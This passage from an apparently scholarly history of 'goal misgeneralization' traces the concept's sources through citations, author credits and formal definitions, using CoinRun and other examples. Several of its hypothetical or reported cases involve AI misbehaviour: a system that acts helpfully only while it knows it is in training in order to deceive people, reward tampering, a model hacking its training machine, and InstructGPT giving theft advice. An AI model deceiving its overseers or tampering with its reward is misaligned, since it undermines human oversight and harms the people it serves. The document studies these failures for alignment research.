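Another argument for novelty is that so many older problems fit goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues compare it with a difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system watches someone's behavior and infers the reward behind it. In 2016 Amin and Singh distinguished two reasons why behavior may not identify the reward. One is that some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, don't change which behavior is best. The other is that two reward functions can favor the same behavior in every situation the system has observed but different behavior elsewhere. The second reason describes the goals "get the coin" and "go right" about as well as anything MIRI wrote that year.

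*Goal Misgeneralization* adds a scheme, published by DeepMind researchers in 2018, that distinguishes what designers wish for, the objective they use, and the objective that best describes what the system does. In this scheme, goal misgeneralization is a gap between the second and the third. This brings the number of older ideas that fit to at least five. They may all describe the problem accurately, but when matches are this easy to find, they are weak evidence that the problem came from any of those ideas.

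### How the failure got its name

The May 2021 preprint by Langosco and his co-authors called the failure "objective robustness failure", using vocabulary Hubinger had proposed the year before. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues adopted for the 2022 version. They said they didn't want the field to have two terms for the same phenomenon, and they wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. That confusion could easily arise because "objective" often means the reward that the designers wrote.

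A reader who went by publication dates alone would credit the wrong team with the name. Langosco and his co-authors presented their paper under the new name at a conference in July 2022, before Shah's paper came out in October.

Changing the name from "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization" also made links to different earlier problems easier to see, though the experiments stayed the same. "Objective robustness" came from Hubinger's attempt to clarify inner alignment, so it suggested a link to mesa-optimization. "Misgeneralization" is close to the ordinary machine learning term "generalization", which means performing well on cases outside the training data.

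Some researchers dislike the new name. One critic objected that it implies there is a natural, correct way to generalize, when the system only did something its designers didn't want. A defender replied that programmers also say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they had planned. The critic suggested "malgeneralization" instead, but worried that people would take it as short for "malign generalization", the term Barnett preferred in 2019.

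A more serious complaint is that the name covers two different problems. A system might learn a slightly wrong concept of happiness and pursue that, or it might pursue no such concept and have a mixture of drives that happened to balance in training. The same complaint applies to the evolution analogy, since humans who invented contraception weren't misgeneralizing a concept of genetic fitness. They had never evolved to pursue one.

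### Two ways of dividing up the problem

Koch and Langosco wrote a separate discussion of terminology in 2021 because people working on these failures were dividing the larger alignment problem in two ways.

The objective-focused scheme comes from Hubinger and his co-authors. In it, designers first need an objective that would lead to good results if a system pursued it perfectly in every situation, and then they need the trained system to pursue that objective.

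Shah suggested the generalization-focused scheme, in which designers first need to get the behavior they want in the training situations. They then need the system to behave acceptably in all other situations, which at minimum means never behaving catastrophically. This scheme doesn't depend on the system having an objective.

Suppose two teams train the same CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. One team's reward program has a bug that gives no reward for a coin in the left half of a level. No coin appears there during training, so the bug never takes effect. If everything else is the same, including the random numbers, the teams end up with identical agents. In the objective-focused scheme, the team with the bug has an extra problem because its objective is wrong, but in the generalization-focused scheme, both teams have the same problem because the bug can't have shaped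 either agent.

Koch and Langosco pointed out a difficulty with the objective-focused scheme. The scheme relies on the behavioral objective, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from what a system does. If the observer takes all behavior at face value, an agent that keeps bumping into a wall has the objective of bumping into that wall and achieves it perfectly, so no agent could ever lose its competence. If the observer discounts some behavior as error, someone has to decide what counts as an error.

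They concluded that failures lie on a spectrum between incompetence and competent pursuit of an unwanted goal. One could even say the CoinRun agent failed to learn the skill of pursuing coins, but they thought it more natural to say that it had learned a robust skill at getting through levels and had the wrong goal.

| | Objective-focused scheme | Generalization-focused scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What designers need first | An objective that is right in every situation | Good behavior in the training situations |
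| What can still go wrong | The system pursues something else | The system behaves unacceptably in new situations |
| The CoinRun result | An agent with the wrong objective | An agent that generalizes competently in an unwanted way |
| Most obvious ancestor | Mesa-optimization, 2019 | Distributional shift, 2016 |

The same experiment thus appears to have a different ancestor depending on which scheme one prefers. MIRI's problem also fits more easily into the generalization-focused scheme, since Koch and Langosco stress that training doesn't fully determine how a system behaves outside training. This is good evidence that some of the apparent ancestry was assigned afterwards. The work could still have descended from older problems, because research can have two sources, and a disagreement about how to classify a result doesn't show which sources the researchers used.

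The replies didn't settle the matter. One reader wanted "inner alignment" to cover every failure of objective robustness, with a separate term for failures that involve mesa-optimization. Another preferred to keep the older diagram and give its boxes the newer meanings. A third asked for an example of a capability failure that one couldn't also describe as an objective failure. Someone else raised the case of a model that hacks the computer it is training on partway through training, which is a hard case for the generalization-focused scheme. Shah strongly preferred that scheme, but noted that his preference wasn't independent evidence for it, since the description of it came from his own talks and comments.

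Koch and Langosco kept the term "objective robustness" for the time being because they didn't want anyone to think they had demonstrated mesa-optimization, which many readers associated with the term "inner misalignment".

A later informal quiz suggests that these categories can be unreliable. More than ten full-time alignment researchers classified two stories about a system that writes changes to software. In the first, people judge the changes correctly during training and reward only the useful ones. Once in use, the system builds farms where it forces people to approve useless changes all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment, a fault in what the designers rewarded. The second story added that the system had noticed it was in training and had written useful changes only to trick people. Almost all the researchers called this inner misalignment.

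The answers are inconsistent. The second story only adds information to the first, so the first should have been judged ambiguous at most. If specialists can contradict themselves like this, placing a failure "under inner alignment" is weak evidence of where the idea came from. The person who set the quiz did, however, consider CoinRun one of the clear cases.

### Rulers, hospitals and snow

An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* applies the new name to older failures in image classification. It describes the skin-lesion classifier that reacted to rulers as having the goal of detecting rulers. In a 2018 study of chest X-rays, a system was more likely to predict pneumonia in images from hospitals with sicker patients, so Shah and colleagues suggest that its goal was to identify the hospital.

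Two more cases date from 2016. One paper, which Shah and colleagues say they do not endorse, tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Its critics suggested that the people labeled as non-criminals were smiling and the others frowning, so the classifier's goal may have been to detect smiles. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then labeled any picture with snow as a wolf.

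This is the plainest example of matching goal misgeneralization to an older problem afterwards. Researchers already called what went wrong in these classifiers "spurious correlation", so it's fair to ask what the new name adds.

The word "goal" adds very little in the ruler case. Under either name, we would expect the classifier to mark a harmless mole as malignant if there is a ruler beside it, and we would try to fix this with training images in which rulers and tumors aren't correlated. The word is more useful for CoinRun. If we know that the agent's goal is to go right, we can predict its route through levels it has never seen, around obstacles in new places, and even through a wall that lets it pass. A classifier only outputs a label, so there is much less behavior to explain with a goal.

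The table that accompanies the classifier cases gives each classifier its own wrong goal but lists the same capability, "image feature detection," in all four rows. Langosco and colleagues say that goal failures are hard to separate from capability failures in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, they say, capabilities roughly correspond to an understanding of how the environment works, and goals to an understanding of what it rewards.

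The redescription does make the classifiers useful for understanding goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues treat them as evidence that designers often leave out the variety their systems need in training, even for a task as simple as labeling images. It should be harder still to vary everything that normally stays fixed while a more general system trains, such as the absence of a major war or the price of clean water. Unlike games designed to produce the failure, the classifiers provide evidence from real use.

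But *Goal Misgeneralization* also concedes that the "lens" of goal misgeneralization only shows that training could produce either the intended goal or the wrong one, and doesn't predict which.

The redescription also creates a problem for the claim of novelty. The wolf study had much the same design as CoinRun: researchers arranged for two features to coincide in training and then found out which one the system had learned. If this counts as goal misgeneralization, someone demonstrated it in 2016, before Langosco and colleagues. They also make a narrower claim, to the first explicit examples in deep reinforcement learning, which the wolf study doesn't affect. Under a broad definition, the failure is common and important, but the 2021 experiments weren't the first to show it. A definition narrow enough to make them the first leaves out most of the failures that people have met in practice.

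### A case where the name would matter

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store raises a different difficulty. GPT-3, the earlier model InstructGPT was based on, responded to the same question with more questions, such as "How can I get away with murder?" InstructGPT gave practical suggestions, so its further training had made it much better at answering questions, including ones it shouldn't answer.

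*Goal Misgeneralization* speculates that this training used mostly innocuous questions, for which informative answers are also harmless, so the model could have learned to be informative regardless of harm. If so, the fix is to add harmful questions to the training. But if the raters would have preferred the advice, adding those questions would only have taught the model to give more of it, and the designers should have changed the raters' instructions instead.

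The distinction between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming is useful for InstructGPT because the two labels would lead to different repairs. But evidence about what the raters would have preferred is missing, unlike in the case of the rulers, where there is plenty of evidence and the label hardly matters. Shah and colleagues call InstructGPT a "possible example," but are less cautious when they summarize their paper's contributions, where they count it as one of two examples found "in the wild." Only the partner-following agent clearly fits that description.

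### Where later work puts it

Recent authors still file goal misgeneralization in different places. The survey by Liu and colleagues puts it under distribution shift.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as the two general ways in which training a system to maximize reward might produce a harmful agent. It identifies misspecification with outer misalignment, so goal misgeneralization takes the place of inner misalignment in the older scheme. The paper adds that both can happen at once, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes that goal badly.

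The same paper says that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that delivers its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. This stretches the term considerably, because Langosco and colleagues say that models that misgeneralize score poorly on the training reward, while a system that controlled its own reward could give itself any score. The two uses are compatible only if one scores the system by the reward its designers meant to give rather than the reward it received.

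*The Veto Variable* puts goal misgeneralization in a separate category from mesa-optimization. It describes the failure as the way a benign goal about human welfare could become a different goal during learning.

Three works are too few to show which placement is most common, but they do show that authors haven't agreed on which older problem to place goal misgeneralization under. One might expect this if the older names were attached afterwards. It is only modest support for novelty, though, because people also reclassify things whose origins are well known. For example, naturalists once classified whales as fish, and reclassifying them as mammals didn't change their ancestry.

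### Hadn't the 2019 texts already said this?

The strongest objection to calling the problem new is that the 2019 account and Mikulik's note had drawn the distinction two years before the experiments, and the maze with red doors even suggested how to test it. On this view, the experimenters only supplied an example.

Koch and Langosco partly agreed. When they announced the results in 2021, they said that such failures might already seem obvious to many people in AI safety, and that they hoped to convince the wider machine learning community. This suggests they didn't think they had just discovered the problem. They wanted their examples to illustrate it as the boat-racing game CoastRunners had illustrated faulty rewards. In that game, an agent had learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race.

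The argument for calling it new is that describing a possible failure is different from defining it and showing that it happens. Ordinary training produced the failure without the built-in optimization step that Hubinger had thought might be necessary. DeepMind researchers then reproduced the CoinRun result. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so the slight influence of the coin that Langosco's team had measured may not hold for such agents in general.

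The experiments also produced findings that the 2019 account hadn't predicted. In one version of the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner, so going to the corner was no longer a perfect proxy for reaching the cheese. They were somewhat surprised that the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The mismatch between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic also suggests that an actor might pursue the wrong goal even if its critic has learned to value situations correctly.

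The CoinRun agent stayed competent when the coin moved, but it had not learned to get the coin. Before 2021, a skeptic could reasonably have said that an agent trained on enough different levels would either learn to get the coin or lose its competence when the coin moved. The evidence and the formal definition were new, but Hubinger and his co-authors had already described the failure.

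## What the citations, credits and author lists show

Hubinger and his co-authors described the failure in 2019, and two teams produced it over the next three years. Documents can show whether those teams got the idea from Hubinger. The evidence is unusually good for Langosco and colleagues, because their May 2021 preprint and the revised 2022 conference version give credit differently.

### Who thought of the experiments

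A borrowed experiment is strong evidence of descent. Nobody can build someone else's experiment without knowing what the other person proposed, and the borrowing shapes the work itself rather than a paragraph about it. The conference version by Langosco and colleagues includes a statement of who contributed what. With the credits in the main text, it gives these origins:

| Experiment | Source of the idea |
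|---|---|
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Lee Sharkey, a member of the team |
| Maze with the cheese in the corner | Hubinger's proposal of September 2019 |
| Maze with the yellow line | No credit given |
| Keys and chests | Matthew Barnett's post of 2019 |
| Cheese placed anywhere in a region of varying size | David Krueger, who joined after the preprint |
| Gridworld check of the formal definition | Langosco and Krueger, with Laurent Orseau running it |

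Two of the four game environments therefore came from the discussion of mesa-optimization. Barnett's post was titled *A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment*. The reference list dates Hubinger's proposal to 2020, which makes the gap between the 2019 paper and the first plans for an experiment look longer than it was.

Sharkey conceived the best-known experiment, the CoinRun demonstration, rather than borrowing it. He also suggested using Procgen, the collection of games that the team adapted. The yellow-line maze closely resembles the maze with red doors that Hubinger and his co-authors had imagined, and may have come from it, though the team doesn't say so. But setting color against shape is also an obvious way to find out which of the two an agent follows, so the resemblance adds little to the other two credits.

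The contribution statement also records that Koch and Langosco "independently proposed the idea" of demonstrating goal misgeneralization. This means that each thought of it without the other, but not necessarily without Hubinger, who had published a list of suggested experiments in 2019. Two people who had read that list could easily have arrived at the same plan. The statement doesn't record what either of them had read, so it is equally consistent with a common source and with separate discoveries.

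One of the DeepMind examples came from outside these lines of research. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and his co-authors thank Ed Hughes for alerting them to the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres. Hughes had helped train that agent.

### How the credit changed between versions

In the first version of the preprint, Langosco and colleagues call the 2019 paper by Hubinger and others "the main inspiration for this paper". This is direct evidence that their work grew out of the earlier paper.

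The phrase is missing from the conference version. In that version, the team credits Hubinger's group and Mikulik with being perhaps the first to distinguish the two failures explicitly, and says these works' arguments about catastrophe motivated its focus. Saying who was first is weaker credit, because one can say it about a predecessor one discovered afterwards, as Cooley could about Gauss. The team does acknowledge influence with the word "motivated", but someone who read only the conference version would underestimate that influence.

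The team doesn't explain the change. It may simply be that Krueger, a new co-author, made major contributions to the writing, and that the paper was now going to a new audience at a machine learning conference. The team also made a firmer claim of novelty. In 2021 it wrote that practitioners might generally know such failures were possible, but that there had not been much discussion of them as a separate kind. In 2022 it claimed that no previous academic work had focused on them.

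The reference lists also changed. The preprint lists 36 works. Four of them are posts on the Alignment Forum, and all four belong to the discussion of mesa-optimization: Barnett's game, Mikulik's note, and Hubinger's experiment and terminology. The conference version adds several older or more general sources:

- Yudkowsky's 2016 text on optimization daemons and Christiano's on the universal prior
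- the 2010 paper by Satinder Singh and others that also used the analogy with evolution
- a 2020 paper on underspecification by Alexander D'Amour and many colleagues

The team may have known some of these works all along, but a reference that first appears in 2022 is poor evidence of what prompted experiments the team had finished by May 2021. To someone who read only the conference version, the 2016 idea of daemons would look like a documented starting point.

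By contrast, the preprint cited Amin and Singh's 2016 work on inverse reinforcement learning from the start. The team's discussion of that work is the closest the preprint comes to MIRI's ambiguity problem, but it doesn't mention MIRI.

The formal definition was also a late addition. In the preprint, the team wrote that formally defining a system's behavioral objective was outside the project's scope. Krueger later proposed basing a definition on "agents and devices", a framework that Orseau and two co-authors published in 2018 for judging whether a system's behavior looks goal-directed. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* was inspired instead by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The definitions are among the best candidates for something new in 2022, but they too have acknowledged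 sources, none of which is distributional shift, inductive ambiguity or mesa-optimization.

### What the papers cite Amodei and colleagues for

Both versions of the paper by Langosco and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Amodei and others, but only for the problem of specifying rewards. The conference version's reference list gives the pages on which each work is cited, and it lists this one on a single page, where the paper contrasts goal misgeneralization with badly specified rewards. Treating the citation as evidence that goal misgeneralization came from distributional shift would repeat Cooley's mistake about Runge.

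The team did consider distributional shift. The preprint has a paragraph on covariate shift, the assumption Amodei and his co-authors started from, but it cites a 2021 paper by Krueger and others. For distributions that change over time, the conference version cites *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others, which Amodei and his co-authors had also cited. Machine learning researchers were studying such shifts well before 2016, and both groups drew on that work, so their shared vocabulary doesn't show that one learned it from the other.

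The DeepMind paper cites the 2016 paper for distributional shift and gives the section number, so somebody on the team evidently knew the section. But a citation like this places a problem in a category, which authors can do after they have finished their experiments.

The introduction is more informative about where the idea came from. Shah and colleagues credit "recent work" there with suggesting that a system can pursue an unintended goal even if its specification is correct, and cite the 2019 paper by Hubinger's group and the one by Langosco's. They also cite the 2016 paper, but for the general concern about catastrophic risk, next to books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. They thus credit Amodei's group with a category and Hubinger's with the idea, though a citation is much weaker credit than "the main inspiration".

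### The other Taylor

Langosco and colleagues don't cite MIRI's 2016 agenda, whose lead author was Jessica Taylor, in either version of the CoinRun paper, and neither does the DeepMind team. The conference version of the CoinRun paper does cite a post Taylor wrote alone in January 2017 about the motivations for another part of MIRI's research. It cites the post for the phrase "subsystem reasoning", one of several early terms in the discussion that led to mesa-optimization.

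This omission is more significant than most because the CoinRun team knew MIRI's work. The conference version cites Yudkowsky on daemons, as well as a paper by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of the environment they act in. MIRI also helped fund the preprint, though the conference version's acknowledgments name Open Philanthropy instead. The team would probably have cited inductive ambiguity identification if they had thought of it as their starting point.

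However, a missing citation can't prove that there was no influence. Authors forget where they met an idea, or they cite the second person they heard it from. Reference lists also leave out conversations. Taylor and colleagues cite the writing of Christiano, who was also one of Amodei's co-authors, but they mention separately that some of their topics came out of conversations with him. Acknowledgments are incomplete too. Shah's team thanks "the many people" who gave feedback, but names only six.

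A citation is sometimes missing only because of a typesetting error. The official conference version of the CoinRun paper lists a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares and others at MIRI. A version posted online has a question mark where that citation apparently belongs, and the entry is missing from its reference list. Someone who checked only that version would count one MIRI paper too few.

The shared interest in KWIK learning is the main documentary link between MIRI's agenda and the DeepMind paper, but it also looks weaker after a check of the references. Taylor and colleagues cite the 2008 conference paper, while Shah and colleagues cite the longer 2011 journal version, which has a fourth author. Amodei and colleagues also cite the journal version, in their section on distributional shift. If Shah and colleagues took the citation from one of the 2016 texts, the paper by Amodei and colleagues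 is a slightly more likely source than MIRI's agenda. More likely, they took it from neither, since a journal version is a natural one to cite.

MIRI's agenda and the DeepMind paper also both cite the 2016 work by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that included the classifier of wolves and huskies, but this overlap means little because they cite it for different reasons. MIRI's researchers were interested in its method for explaining a classifier's decisions, which they thought might help people oversee AI systems. Shah's team was interested in the classifier's use of snow in the background to identify wolves. So the work MIRI's researchers cited in 2016 already included a case that researchers would later call goal misgeneralization.

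### The same people, again and again

Several people took part in both the older work and the newer work.

| Person | Older work | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Lead author of the 2019 paper | Guided the CoinRun project |
| Vladimir Mikulik | Co-author of the 2019 paper | No credit |
| David Krueger | Gave detailed feedback on the 2016 paper by Amodei and others | Joined the CoinRun team after the preprint |
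| Laurent Orseau | Gave detailed feedback on the same paper | Joined the CoinRun team after the preprint |
| Victoria Krakovna | Gave detailed feedback on the same paper | Co-author of the DeepMind paper |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Co-author of the same paper | Gave feedback on the DeepMind paper |
| Jessica Taylor | Lead author of MIRI's agenda; discussed the paper by Amodei and others with its authors | No credit |

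Three people who commented on the 2016 paper later co-wrote one of the demonstration papers, but this gives only limited support to descent from distributional shift. Two of them, Krueger and Orseau, joined the team after the CoinRun preprint, so they can't have brought its idea to the team as co-authors. Orseau missed the deadline for adding authors to the official conference version, which thanks him instead. The team had cited three of Krueger's papers before he joined, but those citations are a link to his papers, not to the 2016 paper.

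Krakovna's case is better, since she had read a draft of the 2016 paper closely. But the paper covered five problems, and the fact that she commented on it six years earlier isn't much evidence that the fifth problem led her or her colleagues to goal misgeneralization.

The same method also works for the rival answers. Mikulik, who helped write the 2019 account, co-wrote a 2020 DeepMind article on specification gaming with Krakovna and three more of the seven people who later wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*. Krueger, who looks like a link to the 2016 paper, also co-wrote the 2018 paper that introduced the "reward-result gap", which Hubinger's group built on. The conference version of the CoinRun paper criticizes that 2018 paper for overlooking systems that don't appear to be optimizing anything.

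In a field this small, almost everyone is connected to everyone else. Shared acquaintances show that an idea could have passed from one group to another, which few would doubt, but they can't show which idea did.

Hubinger and Shah are different because they took part in the work. In both versions, Langosco and colleagues thank them for guidance and feedback "throughout the course of this project". Hubinger had written the 2019 account and proposed one of the experiments. Shah had argued with him in public that September about whether such an agent would need an internal search. Both men wrote those comments before there were any results to explain, so the comments are better evidence than a later recollection would be. Participants can get the sources wrong, as Cooley did in his history of his own algorithm.

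Shah's role also means that the two demonstration papers aren't independent evidence. He advised the first team, suggested the name it adopted for the failure, and then co-led the second team, which cited the first and repeated its CoinRun experiment. Much of the second team's connection to the 2019 account comes through Shah, who had been part of the discussion since that year. The fact that both teams traced their work to that account is therefore less impressive than it would be if they were unconnected.

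## Whether a wrong goal can be told apart from other failures to generalize

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues distinguished incompetence from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. If the two failures really differ, this distinction added something missing from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 account of distributional shift. But if people can describe any failure either way, goal misgeneralization is distributional shift under another name.

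Both papers that demonstrated goal misgeneralization define it in ways meant to separate it from incompetence. One definition relies on how a system behaves, and the other also relies on what people could quickly tune the system to do.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a system's path through a changed environment. The system may be an "agent", which chooses its moves to achieve some goal, or a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes.

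Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so the method averages over many of each:

$$A(\tau) = \sum_{R} \Pr(R)\,A(\tau \mid R), \qquad D(\tau) = \sum_{d} \Pr(d)\,D(\tau \mid d).$$

Here A(τ) is the probability of the path τ if the system is an agent, and D(τ) is its probability if the system is a device. R is a possible reward function, d is a possible rule, and Pr(R) and Pr(d) are their probabilities before anyone has seen the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths,

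$$A(\tau) > D(\tau).$$

The experiment used a grid of 20 × 20 squares. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and all the goals were equally likely. An agent took the shortest path to its goal but sometimes moved at random, and the calculation averaged over every error rate from 0 to 1. A device could observe only whether the square it faced was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

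The table converts the results into odds. A smaller number in the second or third column means that the explanation fits better.

| Path | −log A(τ) | −log D(τ) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for an agent |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for an agent |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for a device |
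| Goal moved, path reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 490 million to 1 for an agent |

These odds assume natural logarithms, which is consistent with the figure for the wandering path. Fifty random moves with four options each have a probability of (1/4)^50, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 69.3. The paper also gives a probability of 0.0674 that the wandering path came from an agent, or odds of about 14 to 1 against. Rounding to 72 and 69 is enough to explain why this differs from 20 to 1.

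The definition gives the correct result in all four cases, but by a much smaller margin for the wandering path than for the others. An agent that errs on nearly every move would look almost the same as a device that moves at random, so a system that has a goal but pursues it very badly is hard to identify with this method.

It was also an easy test, because the paths came from a program, not a trained network. The program imitated what the trained maze agents had done, or what an agent that had memorized a single route would do. The result shows that the definition works on clean examples of each failure.

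The grid also had no equivalent of "go right", the goal in the most famous example. Suppose a system in this grid runs right along an open row until it reaches the edge. A device with the rule "if the square ahead is empty, move right" would do the same, and that rule has a prior probability of 1/4, because there are four possible moves. The goal of reaching the last square in the row has a prior of only about 1/400. The device would therefore be the favored explanation, and the run wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization.

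CoinRun levels contain enemies and obstacles, so a rule this simple would soon get the character killed. But the example suggests that it is useful to speak of a goal when a system behaves as if it had one, making whatever movements the obstacles require to reach the same end. A system that always makes the same movement may only have a habit.

Langosco and colleagues admit that their definition is of limited practical use. Sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments. Multi-agent systems also don't fit naturally into either category.

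### What a system could be tuned to do

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also work without rewards. They call a system capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's prompt or training it on a small amount of extra data. The system's behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well with no tuning. A system then misgeneralizes its goal if three things are true in the new setting:

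1. It has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Their example is a flight-booking assistant that people can tune by changing its weights for cost, stops and night flights. Weights of [1, 0, 0] would make it book the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for counting them. Weights of [−1, −5, −3] would make it book what Alice wants, so it is capable of that too, and its failure to do so comes from the goal it learned.

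The definition by Langosco and colleagues lacks the first condition. Suppose the coin in CoinRun is on a ledge that requires a kind of jump the agent never learned, and the agent runs past it to the end of the level. Its reward is low and its path looks purposeful, so the failure meets their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure unless quick tuning could teach the jump. Their definition better identifies failures that a different goal would have prevented, but it also excludes an agent that had no interest in the coin and couldn't have reached it anyway.

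Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if it can quickly be trained to do it, so much depends on what counts as "quickly". When they turned the partner-following agent's view upside down, it got stuck. If a little extra training would let the agent cope with the inverted view, it already has the capability by their definition. The failure would then count as incompetence only because being stuck doesn't achieve any other goal. "Stay in this spot" doesn't qualify, because they say a goal should be a non-trivial task on which the system scores almost as well as possible.

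Even that standard is a matter of degree. In the gridworld with monsters, the agent trained on short episodes collected too many shields once the monsters were gone, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between the intended one and the fully wrong one.

### The actor and the critic

In CoinRun, two parts of the same agent seemed to reflect different goals. The critic, which estimates future reward, assigned high value to being near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. The actor, which chooses the moves, moved the agent through the wall whenever possible.

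Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are hard to interpret, though, and the team says the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

In a typical attempt where the agent could pass through the wall, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent kept going, although the critic rated the far side lower. The team concludes that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, even though they shared an image-processing network.

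Under both definitions, the agent's goal was to go right, because both depend on what the agent does. The critic's preference for the wall affected how the actor learned, but the critic never chooses the agent's moves.

But suppose someone kept the critic unchanged and replaced the actor with a program that predicts the result of each move and picks the one the critic rates highest. The new system would probably stop at the wall, because the critic's ratings would now determine its goal. So a goal depends on how a system uses its parts, and finding something like a preference inside a network isn't enough to show what the whole system will pursue.

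### One behavior, many explanations

There is a more general reason to doubt that behavior can reveal a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might work out what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and the other is a "planner" p, which turns wants into behavior, mistakes included. A pair fits the observed policy π if

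$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line because a planner that produces π for every reward function satisfies the claim. The table applies this to the CoinRun agent.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses its moves |
|---|---|
| To reach the right-hand end | Competently |
| To get the coin | It plays as it does whatever it wants |
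| Nothing | It plays as it does whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It picks the move it likes best at each step |
| To avoid exactly the moves it makes | It picks the move it likes least at each step |

All five explanations predict the same moves in every possible level, but only the first is goal misgeneralization. The second describes an agent that has the right goal but can't pursue it.

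This problem is worse than the one Amin and Singh described in 2016, in which two goals fit what an observer has seen but lead to different behavior in other situations. Moving the coin shows whether the agent heads for the coin or for the right-hand end. That test can't rule out the second row of the table, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

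Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't help identify its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits the behavior can be used to compute the agent's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra instructions can turn the policy into one of the silly explanations, such as that the agent wants nothing. The silly explanations are therefore always among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a person, with realistic wants and biases, to be more complicated. They call these results semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language.

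They conclude that an observer needs to add assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which can't come from observation alone. Both definitions of goal misgeneralization also add something to observation. Langosco and colleagues assume that an agent takes the shortest path apart from random errors, and that its goal is to reach one particular square, so they don't consider an agent that wants the coin but always goes elsewhere. Shah and colleagues instead add information from tuning the system, which can reveal something that watching it doesn't. Two systems that behave identically might still differ in how quickly people could teach them to get the coin.

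The same issue came up in the comments on *2-D Robustness*, the note in which Vladimir Mikulik proposed measuring robustness of capability and of alignment separately. A reader asked for an example of a capability failure that wasn't also a failure of the objective. Someone offered an image classifier, but the reader replied that it fails at the objective "classify pandas accurately". A better example followed, of robots that plan by searching for actions that score well on a hand-written reward. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may fail to find a good plan, but the designers can read the reward and see that it is correct.

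One could still infer a reward that the robot's clumsy movements would maximize and call that its real goal. The commenter who gave the example acknowledged this, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, but thought it went too far. The reader then asked why anyone would use two measures of robustness if a policy can't be divided into a planner and a reward.

The answer was that the theorem shows only that the division needs extra assumptions, and people routinely have extra information. They can often tell when someone is failing through incompetence, and they can experiment on a model by prompting it differently or training it a little more. This answers the theorem well but leaves some cases unclear. The robot is easy because its reward and search are separate programs. The CoinRun agent is harder because one network handles everything, and experiments that train new agents from scratch with the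 coin elsewhere don't show how quickly someone could retune the old one.

Another commenter, William_S, suggested under *2-D Robustness* a way to measure capability separately from the goal. The method is to infer a reward from what the system does in the new situation, then count how many training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on that reward. Inferring the reward still requires an assumption about planning. But the method would correctly give a low capability score to an agent stuck against a wall. Such an agent might appear to have the goal of staying there, and a fresh system could learn to do that almost immediately.

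### Different failures, different repairs

A wrong goal is also worth distinguishing from incompetence if the two respond differently to the same change. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better predictions reduce incompetence but can make a wrong goal more harmful.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts to visit colored spheres. It gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one, but its predictions are poor enough that it reaches the sphere it is aiming for only half the time. If it aims for the correct spheres, it scores 5, and perfect predictions would raise its score to 10. If it aims for the wrong spheres, it scores -5, and perfect predictions would lower its score to -10. Having a wrong goal is therefore a different failure from predicting poorly, because better predictions raise the score when the goal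 is right and lower it when the goal is wrong.

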